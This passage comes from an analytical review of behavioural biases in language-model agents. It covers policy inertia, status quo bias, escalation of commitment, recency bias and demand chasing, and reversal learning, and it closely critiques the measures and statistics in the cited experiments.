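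Uncertainty about the effects of a policy is another reason for caution, which the economist William Brainard analysed in 1967. His argument can be adapted to a mayor who knows what the present restriction does but not what a change would do. Suppose that each point of tightening lowers infections by $k$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A large change then carries a large risk of missing in either direction. To minimise the expected squared miss, the mayor should close only part of the gap:

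$$\text{share closed} = \frac{k^2}{k^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $k$, which is already a lot of uncertainty, the mayor should go 80% of the way, so $r$ is 0.2. To justify an $r$ of 0.8, $\sigma$ would have to be twice $k$. With a bell-shaped distribution, the mayor would then have to believe there is a 31% chance that tightening restrictions increases infections. This kind of uncertainty can justify mild inertia, but it is a poor justification for strong inertia.

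This reasoning doesn't always justify even mild inertia. If the mayor is uncertain about the effects of every level of restriction, including the present one, the same reasoning supports a milder restriction but gives no reason to move to it gradually. Rudebusch stresses this difference between a weak response and a slow one. When he let all the coefficients of his economic model vary at random, the best value of $r$ fell slightly.

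Woodford's *Optimal Monetary Policy Inertia* shows that gradual changes in interest rates can work better than abrupt ones. Long-term rates depend on what people expect short-term rates to be, so a small rise that everyone expects to last can restrain spending as much as a large, brief one. This works only if the public looks ahead and believes the central bank will persist. Rudebusch calculated the best $r$ under a range of assumptions about the public's foresight and the bank's aims, and got values from about −0.6 to almost 1.

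None of these reasons applies in the simulated mayor's city. Changing the restriction carries no penalty there, and the townspeople respond only to current cases, if they respond at all, not to the policy they expect next month. The model may still have picked up the idea from its training text that a mayor should not reverse course every week. If so, its inertia would be a mistake in the simulation but could be good judgement in a real city.

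Designers sometimes build inertia into an agent. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language models play households, firms, a government and a central bank. The bank sets its interest rate every January by a formula that includes a smoothing term, added so that rates would change as gradually as real ones do. A high lag coefficient for that bank would result from the formula and would not be evidence of inertia in the language model.

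### The dispute over interest rates

Economists often use a Taylor rule to describe how a central bank sets interest rates. The rule is a formula based on inflation and the output gap, the difference between the economy's output and its sustainable level. Rudebusch fitted one to the Federal Reserve's decisions from late 1987 to the end of 2004. The formula missed the actual rate by 0.82 percentage points on average, and the misses lasted for many months. When he added the previous quarter's rate to the formula, the average miss fell to 0.29 points, and the coefficient on that rate was 0.78.

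With an $r$ of about 0.8, a Federal Reserve that wanted rates one point higher would raise them by 0.2 points in the first quarter and by only 0.6 within a year. Many economists accepted that it behaved this way. Rudebusch thought the inertia was largely an illusion, created by persistent influences missing from the formula. For example, the Federal Reserve kept rates unusually low in 1992 and 1993, when banks were reluctant to lend, and again during the financial crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998.

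The events of 1995 are the hardest for partial adjustment to explain. At the start of the year, the actual rate matched the formula's recommendation. Over the following months, the recommended rate fell by almost two points, while the actual rate rose by one. Inertia can only slow a central bank's movement towards its target, so it can't explain that rise.

Some of the misses also came from inaccurate data. Between 1996 and 1998, officials believed the output gap was about a percentage point higher than later estimates showed. Since Rudebusch's formula raises the rate by 0.92 points for every point of the gap, this error alone could have kept rates almost a point above the level the formula gives with the later data.

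To get around the limits of such regressions, Rudebusch (2001) used financial market data in *Term structure evidence on interest rate smoothing and monetary policy inertia*. As the San Francisco Fed's *How sluggish is the Fed* explains, if the central bank makes only 20% of a desired change this quarter, investors should be able to predict the 80% still to come. In one of Rudebusch's models, forecasts should explain about 45% of the variation in rate changes two quarters ahead if $r$ is 0.8, and about 10% if there is no inertia. Prices in the futures market, where investors bet on interest rates, explained 11% between 1988 and 2000.

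Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2012), in *Why Are Target Interest Rate Changes So Persistent*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used the forecasts Federal Reserve staff had made at the time, which avoids the problem of later revisions. In their simplest regressions, inertia and persistent shocks fit the data almost equally well, which shows why the question had remained open for so long. A formula with inertia, with a lag coefficient of 0.83, explained 99% of the variation in the interest rate, while one with no inertia but with persistent shocks, whose autocorrelation was 0.96, explained 97%. When they allowed for both, the lag coefficient was 0.81 and the autocorrelation of the shocks was 0.46, but slightly different versions of the formula gave quite different answers.

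Coibion and Gorodnichenko's more telling tests used cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If the persistence came from shocks to policy, the central bank should still respond promptly to a change in oil supply or taxes. They isolated the part of the economic forecasts that came from such outside events and again found lag coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8, so the central bank responded slowly to those events too.

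They also questioned whether investors knew enough to predict the Federal Reserve's next moves. The Federal Reserve staff's assumptions about future rates explained 20% of the changes in rates two quarters ahead, compared with 11% for the futures market. Three quarters ahead, the figures were 12% and 3%. The market's forecasts improved after the Federal Reserve began to publish more about its thinking in 2000, but the staff's did not.

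The transcripts of its meetings support the same conclusion. In March 1994, when the rate was 3.25%, chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that it would eventually have to reach 4% to 4.5%, adding that "the question is not whether but when". He proposed a quarter-point increase because he thought a series of small, predictable steps would unsettle markets less. This is strong evidence that, at least in that year, the central bank was deliberately moving gradually towards a known target.

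The size of the inertia remains in dispute. Coibion and Gorodnichenko could not entirely rule out persistent shocks. They consider the staff's 20% consistent with strong inertia, but it is well below the 45% in Rudebusch's model. An earlier analysis, which Rudebusch discusses, estimated how much of the gap between actual and desired rates came from partial adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 88%. In *Monetary Policy Inertia: More a Fiction than a Fact*, Consolo and Favero found much less inertia than usual after correcting for weak instruments, which are outside variables too loosely related to the forecasts they were supposed to isolate.

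Overall, the evidence favours some real inertia, though probably less than a lag coefficient of 0.8 suggests. Economists had to infer this from a single history because they could not give the committee a false record of its last decision. Researchers can do this with a language-model agent.

### Preferring the policy already in place

Status quo bias is a preference for existing arrangements over equally good alternatives. It could make an agent keep its last setting, but it can also affect a model's first decision.

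Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested language models for status quo bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications* in 2026. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they put more than 7,500 queries, each to at least six models, about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy. The policy questions were a controlled experiment, which ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes in detail.

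In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asked a chatbot about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented every version both as a new policy and as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six models, or 28,800 in all. Another AI model classified the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The models supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

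DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes the models as 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping existing policies than changing them. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. The models supported existing policies about twice as often as new ones.

The effect was similar across models, and differences between them accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. But ScholarPeer reports no clear status quo bias in the advice on recipes or home heating, and the researchers considered their evidence on electric cars tentative.

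People respond to the same manipulation. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample read a description of a town designed for walking and cycling. Those who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. This change in the description affected ratings more than whether participants cycled or regularly drove.

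The Waterloo experiment doesn't measure policy inertia, because the model had not chosen the existing policy and made no sequence of decisions. Policy inertia can even conflict with a preference for the normal state of affairs. Suppose a mayor imposes a temporary restriction of 40% in a city that is normally open. Inertia would favour keeping it at 40% for another week, whereas a preference for normality would favour returning to 0%.

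Status quo bias may be one cause of policy inertia. A prompt that reports last week's restriction also shows the model which policy is in place, and the model may favour that policy simply because it is in place. A researcher could test this by attributing the last setting to a previous mayor in half of the prompts. If the model stayed just as close to the last setting in those prompts, its inertia would not depend on having chosen that setting itself.

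### Putting more into a failing course

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, or invest more in it, because one has already invested in it. It can resemble inertia, but an agent with inertia alone always chooses something between its last setting and its target. If the shop's agent ordered 90 units last week and its target is 75, partial adjustment gives an order between 75 and 90. Ordering 100 to try to recover losses would move the agent away from its target, which inertia can't explain. Inertia can also be just as strong after a good week as after a loss.

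Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in 6,500 trials. They adapted a classic experiment in which people invested more in a failing business when they were responsible for the original investment. The model played a financial executive and gave $10 million in research funding to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment.

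| Who made the first investment | Later results | Average given to the same division, out of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Poor | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Poor | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model gave less to a failing division, and slightly less still when it had chosen that division itself, which is the reverse of the human pattern. This suggests that the model could readily abandon its own earlier choice when the new facts were clear and it had a fresh decision to make.

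In the next study the model advised a vice-president who had already made the first investment. In 500 trials after poor results, it never endorsed putting more money into the same division. Barkett and colleagues report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of all trials in this study, but that figure counts support for any plan, including plans to move the money elsewhere. After good results, the model endorsed continuing with the successful division in only 5.6% of trials and switching away from it in 85.8%, although in the first study it had given most of the money to the successful division.

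Two copies of the model then discussed the investment over three rounds of messages, always after poor results. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. Such a large difference would matter to anyone who expects a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, but the published figures contain an error. Barkett and colleagues report the average share of money for the consumer division as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates. The conditions had almost equal numbers of trials, so the overall average share should be about 0.73, but the same table gives 0.487. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

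The last study gave the model several reasons to protect a failing division. The model played a vice-president who had championed the division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, feared losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97% of the trials.

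Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but they ran no version without the pressures, so they can't separate the effect of the long commitment from that of the stock options, which gave the character a financial reason to favour the division. The model also hadn't made the earlier decisions, which were only described in the prompt. The study therefore doesn't show that the model's own past choices influenced it, but it does show that a role can lead a model to support a failing project, which is a practical concern for anyone who gives an agent a detailed character.

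## How much weight the latest data deserve

An agent that follows last week's demand closely may be right to do so. Old records are nearly useless if customers' tastes change every week, but if demand varies around a fixed level, last week's figure is one observation among many. A claim of recency bias therefore needs a benchmark, which is the weight the best possible forecaster would give the newest observation in the same task. The study of the simulated mayor had no benchmark of this kind, but several other experiments did, because the researchers generated the data themselves.

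### The best weight in a stable world and in a drifting one

Suppose the shop's manager knows that demand varies around a fixed level but doesn't know the level. The best simple forecast is the average demand over all the weeks so far, which gives each of $n$ observations a weight of $1/n$. The newest week has a weight of 10% after ten weeks and less than 2% after a year. A manager who already knows the distribution of demand should give the newest week no weight.

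Now suppose that the level itself takes a random step every week, and that demand equals the level plus noise. The best rule moves the forecast part of the way towards each new figure:

new forecast = old forecast + K × (latest demand − old forecast)

The best $K$ depends on $q$, the variance of the weekly drift divided by the variance of the noise. Let $P$ be the variance of the manager's error about the level just before the new figure arrives, with the variance of the noise as the unit. The best weight is $K = P/(P+1)$, the share of a surprise that typically comes from a wrong forecast and not from noise. The new figure reduces the error variance to $P(1-K)$, which equals $K$, and the next step of drift adds $q$. In the long run, then, $P = K + q$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $K^2 + qK - q = 0$, so

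$$K = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 units and the level typically moves by 2 units a week, $q$ is 0.01 and $K$ is about 0.10. If the level typically moves by 20 units, $q$ is 1 and $K$ is about 0.62. After a forecast of 75 and a demand of 90, the first manager should raise the forecast to about 76 and the second to about 84. The weight on each past figure is multiplied by $1-K$ every week, so the latest seven weeks carry about half the total weight for the first manager, and the latest three carry 94% for the second.

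Using the wrong weight increases forecast error more in one direction than in the other. The table gives the average squared error in forecasting next week's demand, again in units of the noise variance.

| Drift | Weight of 0.10 on the newest figure | Weight of 0.62 on the newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (q = 0.01) | 1.11 | 1.46 |
| Fast (q = 1) | 6.57 | 2.62 |

Overreacting in the slow world makes a forecaster's error 1.32 times as large as necessary, while underreacting in the fast world makes it 2.5 times as large. A manager who doesn't know which world the shop is in therefore has some reason to give the newest data more weight.

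### Too much weight in one world, too little in another

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models a forecasting task from an earlier experiment on people. The participant forecasts the next day's demand from past figures, and the researchers estimate how much weight the participant gives to the latest forecast error. The right weight is 0 in the stable version. In the unstable version, the drift has 16 times the variance of the noise, so the formula gives a right weight of 0.94.

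| Forecaster | Stable series (best weight 0) | Unstable series (best weight 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |

All the models overreacted in the stable series and underreacted in the unstable one. Qwen-72B would have appeared to have recency bias if tested only on the stable series, and the opposite bias if tested only on the unstable one. It adjusted too little to the difference between them. The weight it gave the latest data should have risen by 0.94 from the stable series to the unstable one, but it rose by only 0.11.

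People gave the newest figure even more weight than the models did, which hurt them in the stable series and helped them in the unstable one. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary chat models with optional reasoning modes switched off, so the results may understate what a model can do when it works through the history step by step.

### Choosing whatever paid best last time

The clearest evidence of extreme recency comes from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), in which agents chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the agent learned what it had earned and what the other option would have paid. The payoff probabilities never changed, so every past trial deserved equal weight, but the instructions didn't mention this.

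The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, with 40 agents for each combination of task, model and format. One format gave the agents only the preceding conversation as history, while the other also restated all earlier choices and payoffs in every prompt. The researchers recruited 110 people for comparison, and each person or agent did one of four tasks.

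They then compared the choices with simple rules. A recency rule picks whichever option paid more on the last trial, and an averaging rule picks the one with the higher average payoff so far. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule.

| | Recency rule, mean of four tasks | Averaging rule, mean of four tasks | Recency rule, task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, conversation | 91 | 57 | 100 |
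| Gemini, history restated | 84 | 67 | 88 |
| GPT, conversation | 78 | 51 | 100 |
| GPT, history restated | 82 | 61 | 87 |
| People | 67 | 65 | 58 |

The averages in the first column, 78% to 91% for the models and 67% for people, need careful interpretation because an agent can match the recency rule without following it. In task 1, option A always pays nothing, while B pays 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 10. The recency rule picks B after every gain, so an agent that always chose B would match it on about 90% of trials. People chose B 71% of the time. If they had done so at random, they would have matched the rule about 67% of the time, which is the figure Horowitz and Plonsky observed.

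Task 4 is a better test. On each trial, either A pays 6 and B nothing, or B pays 9 and A nothing, with equal odds. An agent that ignored the last trial would match the recency rule half the time. People matched it 58% of the time, and both models matched it every time in the conversation format. B averages 4.5 points a trial and A averages 3. An agent that follows the last payoff switches between them at random, so it averages 3.75, a sixth less than it would earn by always choosing B.

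The agents' responses to rare events support the same conclusion. After B lost 10 points in task 1, the models mostly avoided it on the next trial. One trial later they were choosing B about as often as before, although the loss was still in the history. People were instead least sensitive to the rare event three trials after it happened and then became more sensitive again, a pattern that earlier researchers attribute to a search for regularities in the sequence.

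Restating the whole history helped Gemini in tasks 3 and 4, where its choices improved steadily, but made no consistent difference elsewhere. The sampling temperature had little effect. GPT-4o mini in the conversation format was also a partial exception to the recency pattern. A rule based only on its own last payoff, ignoring what the other option would have paid, matched 88% of its choices, though it still used almost nothing from before the last trial.

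Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that a model trained to continue text learns to rely on whatever came last, because recent sentences are usually the most relevant. This is plausible for their task, but a general tendency to favour the end of the text would not explain why Zhang and colleagues' models gave the newest figure too little weight in the unstable series.

### Demand chasing in the newsvendor problem

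Demand chasing means moving orders towards the last observed demand even when demand is independent from period to period. The usual human benchmark comes from Schweitzer and Cachon's *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000). Business students placed 30 orders for a product, knowing that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12 francs. The best order was 225 in the half of the experiment where a unit cost 3 francs, and 75 in the half where it cost 9.

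The students repeated their previous order 64.3% of the time. They moved it towards the last demand in 24.7% of decisions and away from it in 11.0%. Schweitzer and Cachon considered the effect of demand chasing small. The students made a larger error in their average order, which stayed too close to the middle of the range, at 177 for the cheap product and 134 for the expensive one.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B. Each model placed 15 orders under each cost, with ten repetitions of every condition. The prompt stated the distribution of demand but didn't explicitly say that the rounds were independent. Liu and colleagues assumed they were when calculating the best order.

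They sorted the decisions by how far the previous order had missed demand. The table shows how often the next order moved towards that demand after the smallest quarter of misses and after the largest quarter.

| | Expensive product first: smallest misses | Expensive product first: largest misses | Cheap product first: smallest misses | Cheap product first: largest misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 86% | 71% | 93% |
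| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 11% | 83% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38% | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| People | 23% | 17% | 25% | 38% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models greatly amplify a human bias. But most of the gap arises because the models almost always changed their orders, while people usually left theirs alone. That is a different fault from being more likely to move towards the last demand when changing an order. Among the students who saw the cheap product first, 37.5% of orders after the largest misses moved towards demand and only 3.7% moved away. When those students changed an order, they therefore moved it towards demand 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-4. An agent can also repeat its choices less than people do in one task and show strong policy inertia in another.

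A second problem with counting moves towards demand is that even an agent that ignores demand will often move towards it. If an agent picks every order at random from 1 to 300, two thirds of its changes will go towards the last demand. For example, if it ordered 20 units last week, last week's demand was probably higher, and its next order will probably be higher too. The rate will be about 53% after the smallest quarter of misses and 83% after the largest quarter, because a large miss usually means that the previous order was extreme. Liu and colleagues interpret this same rise from small misses to large ones as demand chasing.

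LLaMA-8B moved towards demand less often than the random agent, so its figures are no evidence of chasing. GPT-4 did so more often than the random agent, particularly after small misses. The models' orders clustered near the middle of the range, which lowers the random benchmark. A random agent whose orders were spread evenly over the middle third would move towards demand about 71% of the time after the largest misses. Some of the chasing by GPT-4 and GPT-4o is therefore probably real, but its size can't be determined from these percentages. Many of the percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that each is based on few decisions.

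The models' explanations also offer some evidence of recency bias. GPT-4 described small deviations as "new trends" or greater volatility, even though the prompt had stated a fixed distribution. In one round, after seeing high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75.

Researchers who study human behaviour have argued over how to measure demand chasing. *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited* used simulations to show that several common measures often detect chasing in orders unrelated to past demand, and proposed using the simple correlation between each order and the previous demand. *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"* (2020) replied that autocorrelation had caused the false positives, and defended regressions based on partial adjustment.

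The correlation avoids false alarms, but it measures how consistently orders follow demand, not how much they change in response. In the shop whose orders follow 15 + 0.5 × last order + 0.3 × last demand, the correlation would be 0.87 if nothing else affected the orders. It would still be 0.87 if the weight on last demand were 0.03, even though an extra 30 customers would then add less than one unit to the next order. A regression with separate coefficients for the last order and the last demand would distinguish these cases. It would also give the random agent a demand coefficient of about zero.

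*AIM-Bench*, which used the correlation, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. The five models it tested, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o, chased demand less than people do and often not at all. It estimated that GPT-4o ordered almost exactly the average demand, and an agent that orders the same amount every week can't be chasing demand. GPT-4o appears in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The measures and prompts also differed. The correlation is also imprecise in short runs, because 20 rounds provide only 19 pairs of figures, and chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.

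The prompt did affect the orders themselves. When Liu and colleagues added the formula for the best order and changed the demand range to 901 to 1,200, GPT-4o ordered 1,126 on average, and the best order was 1,125. GPT-4 came within about 1% of the best order, although its explanations still mentioned managing risk when a loss was impossible.

### Forecasting a series of known persistence

In these tasks the right weight was usually zero or close to it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) varied the right weight widely, using an adapted version of an experiment in which people forecast a series of the same form as the sunscreen shop's temperatures. A share $\rho$ of each value, called the persistence, carries over to the next period, and the random shocks have a standard deviation of 20. There is no measurement noise, so the best forecast of the next value uses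 only the latest one, with a weight of exactly $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 30. For a forecast five periods ahead, the weight falls to $\rho^5$, or about 0.08, and the best forecast is about 4.

Bini and colleagues simulated 100 series for each of six values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1. They showed a model a chart of the first 40 values and had it forecast the next two, then showed it one more value and had it forecast again, for five rounds. They used the forecasts to calculate the persistence that the model appeared to assume.

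The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were close to the truth when they forecast one period ahead. The smaller ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, treated the series as more persistent than it was, especially when the true persistence was low. People make the same mistake, and so did the larger models when they forecast five periods ahead.

That last result may be less serious than it sounds, because the researchers calculated persistence by taking the fifth root of the weight each forecast put on the latest value. If a series has no persistence and a model gives the latest value a weight of 0.05, the fifth root is 0.55, which looks like a serious misreading of the series. Yet a latest value of 50 would add only 2.5 to the forecast. The longer forecasts were biased in the direction that Bini and colleagues report, but the weights would be a better guide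 to how much the bias affected them.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the task with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, using numbers instead of charts. The model's forecast revisions overshot at all six levels of persistence, which economists call overreaction. Telling the model to act as "a sophisticated rational investor" made practically no difference. Adding a paragraph that defined the bias and told the model to avoid it had little effect for the least persistent series but removed about two fifths of the overshooting for the most persistent one. The prompt may have contributed to the overshooting because it asked for the change from the latest value, which made that value the starting point of every forecast.

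Gao and colleagues then trained the model further on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts. On new series from the same kind of process, the remaining overshooting was too small to distinguish from zero. The model could evidently weight the data properly, but only after training on examples.

The model showed a similar bias in forecasts of real share prices. It received 12 monthly returns for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, without the company's name or the dates. For every extra percentage point of return in the latest month, it forecast 0.39 points more for the next month. The month before that had a weight of only 0.11. After training on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, the model gave the latest month a weight of −0.12, since in those data a good month tended to precede a slightly worse one. The original model's positive weight therefore had the wrong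 sign. The warning about the bias reduced that weight from 0.39 to 0.23, while the instruction to be rational raised it to 0.43.

The age of the models limits what these results imply about agents in use now. Horowitz and Plonsky, Liu and colleagues, and Bini and colleagues all used models from 2024 or earlier, and even the April 2026 repeat used one from 2025. Current models are far more capable, and an agent that can run code could calculate an average or estimate the persistence of a series directly. Among the 2024 models, the larger ones made better next-step forecasts, which also suggests that capability helps. But none of these experiments tested a 2026 model, and a model that can do the calculation won't necessarily do it when prompted only for a number.

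### When the agent doesn't know how stable the world is

Favouring new data may be reasonable for a model, because prices, tastes and weather do change in most of the situations described in its training text. If nothing in the prompt indicates that conditions are stable, it might be sensible to allow for the possibility that they aren't.

The formula shows how much extra weight this defence can justify. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that demand drifts slowly, with $q = 0.01$, and a 10% chance that it drifts fast, with $q = 1$. The expected error of any fixed weight depends on the average $q$, which is 0.109, so the best fixed weight on the newest figure is 0.28. That is nearly three times the best weight if slow drift were certain. At even odds, the best weight is 0.50.

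*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes a case where this caution would help. Average demand jumped from 100 to 200 units in period 16 of a simulation. The first figure after the jump was 273, while earlier ones had ranged from 46 to 137. The model's output included two possible explanations, an outlier or a "new seasonal regime", and both were reasonable guesses after a single figure. By period 20, a plain average of all the data would be only about 125, whereas a forecaster who put a weight of 0.62 on the latest figure would have reached about 199. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov (2022) argue in *Naïve Newsvendor Adjustments* that even demand chasing, which researchers usually treat as a mistake, can be useful under certain conditions.

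The defence works best for the agents in Horowitz and Plonsky's study, which had no information about the payoffs at the start, but it should weaken as evidence accumulates. In task 4, the option that had just won was no more likely than the other to win the next trial. An agent with 50 trials in its context could have counted how often the same option won twice in a row and found that it happened about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a world in which only the last trial matters. A merely cautious agent would have relied less on the last payoff as the trials went on. In most cases, however, the models' choices barely improved between the first 20 trials and the last 20. The main exception was Gemini on tasks 3 and 4 in the restated format.

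The defence is even weaker for the newsvendor experiments, because the prompt gave the distribution of demand. A model could have allowed for a link between successive weeks, but one ordinary figure between 1 and 300 was no good reason to infer a new trend.

Bini and colleagues came closest to testing the defence. Their basic prompt already described the series as a "stable random process". Another version gave the equation for the series, explained that the process was fixed, and stated that $\rho$ lay between 0 and 1, apparently without giving its value. If uncertainty about whether the world was stable had caused the bias, this information should have reduced it. Instead, the larger models' next-step forecasts became more biased, while the same information had made no difference to people. The description may have distracted the models from the data, or the mention of persistence may have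 led them to expect more of it. Uncertainty about stability therefore can't be the whole explanation for recency bias, and describing the world correctly in the prompt doesn't reliably reduce it.

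## Repeating a choice after the environment has changed

In several recent experiments, language models kept choosing an option long after it had stopped being the best one, even though the history in their context included repeated losses. An agent that relies heavily on the newest data should detect such a change quickly.

### Reversal learning and its measures

Psychologists study this behaviour with reversal learning tasks. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is rewarded more often, and at some point the other becomes the better option without warning. Even the better option sometimes goes unrewarded, so a missed reward can be bad luck or the first sign of a change.

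Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave this task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. The model plays a space explorer who visits planet E or planet V on each trial and gains or loses 100 gold coins. The prompt includes every earlier choice and outcome, along with a warning that the better planet may change several times and can still bring a loss. The model must answer with a single letter. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials under each of two schedules.

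The game has three hidden states. In one, planet E wins 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another, the odds are reversed, and in the third, both planets win half the time. The fixed schedule always goes from "E better" to "equal" to "V better" and then repeats. The random schedule picks the next state at random from the other two.

Win-stay is the rate at which an agent repeats its choice after a gain, and lose-shift is the rate at which it switches after a loss. Perseveration length is the number of consecutive trials, immediately after a change of state, on which the agent still chooses the formerly best option. Post-reversal regret is the difference between the best option's chance of winning and the chosen option's, summed here over at most 20 trials after each change. Each wrong choice adds 0.6. Wang and colleagues multiply the total by 100 and express it in coins, so dividing their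 figures by 60 gives the average number of wrong choices after a change.

| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration length (trials) | Wrong choices after a change | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 7.7 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 136.1 |
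| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 131.1 |
| People | | 0.495 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 137.4 |

All three models repeated a choice that had just been rewarded more than 93% of the time. They differed from people mainly after a loss, when people changed planets about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 about a fifth to a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek hardly ever.

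A player who is 90% sure that E is the better planet should stay after one loss but leave after a second in a row. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so the first loss cuts the odds that E is better from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and the second cuts them to 9 to 16. On the worse planet, where 80% of trials are losses, two losses in a row take 2.8 trials on average. By this rough standard, people left the old planet at about the right time, and the models were much too slow.

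But people gained little by leaving a planet quickly. They made 5.9 wrong choices after the environment changed, slightly more than Gemini did under the random schedule. A player who switches after half of all losses also leaves the better planet after many losses that were only bad luck.

Most of these differences don't show up in total wins. Gemini won 136.1 times under the random schedule, almost as often as people did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a high total can coexist with rigid behaviour. But neither total is very high, since someone who flipped a coin on every trial would win 125 times on average, only 12 fewer than people did.

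DeepSeek's 84 wins under the fixed schedule are harder to explain. An agent that never switched from planet E would win roughly 110 to 115 times. Failing to switch therefore can't by itself explain DeepSeek's result, and something else must have led it to choose the wrong planets at the wrong times.

### When the agent's choices trigger the change

The agent's own choices partly determine when the state changes. Each state has a target planet, normally the better one. When the planets are equal, the target is the one that was worse before. The state ends once the agent has chosen the target in at least 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials, whichever comes first.

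This rule makes the game harder for better players. Suppose an agent needs three trials to find the better planet and then stays there. The state ends after ten trials, so the agent is wrong 30% of the time. If every state lasted 16 trials, it would be wrong only 19% of the time. An agent that is stuck on the wrong planet always gets the full 16 trials, and it faces about 15 changes per run, compared with about 25 for the quicker agent. The total number of wins therefore understates the difference between the two agents.

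The human figures come from the same kind of game. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used the same switch rule in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, so their faster learners also faced more changes. They excluded anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time, a threshold DeepSeek would have missed under the fixed schedule. The comparison therefore favoured people if it used only the remaining participants.

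The perseveration figures are also problematic because DeepSeek's average lengths are 19.6 and 27.4 trials, but no state lasts more than 16. The count evidently continues into later states, where the old planet may have become the best one again.

Under the random schedule, some of the choices that the measure counts as perseveration are correct from the start. After a state in which E is better, the equal state follows half the time, and half of those times the game then returns to "E better". So in a quarter of cases, the "formerly best" planet is also the best one now.

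Wang and colleagues report that the random schedule increased perseveration but reduced regret, which they interpret as greater rigidity alongside better overall performance. That quarter of cases could explain most of both results for Gemini and GPT-5.2. If the models made no wrong choices in those cases and behaved as before in the rest, their regret would fall by 25%. It fell by 21% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's perseveration length would rise from 7.2 to 10.1 if it stayed for about 18 trials in those cases, which is plausible because the planet remains correct for at least seven trials and the count continues after that. These figures are therefore poor evidence that unpredictability makes the models more rigid. The low lose-shift rates are better evidence of slow adaptation because they don't depend on this measure.

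### Fixed preferences between equal options

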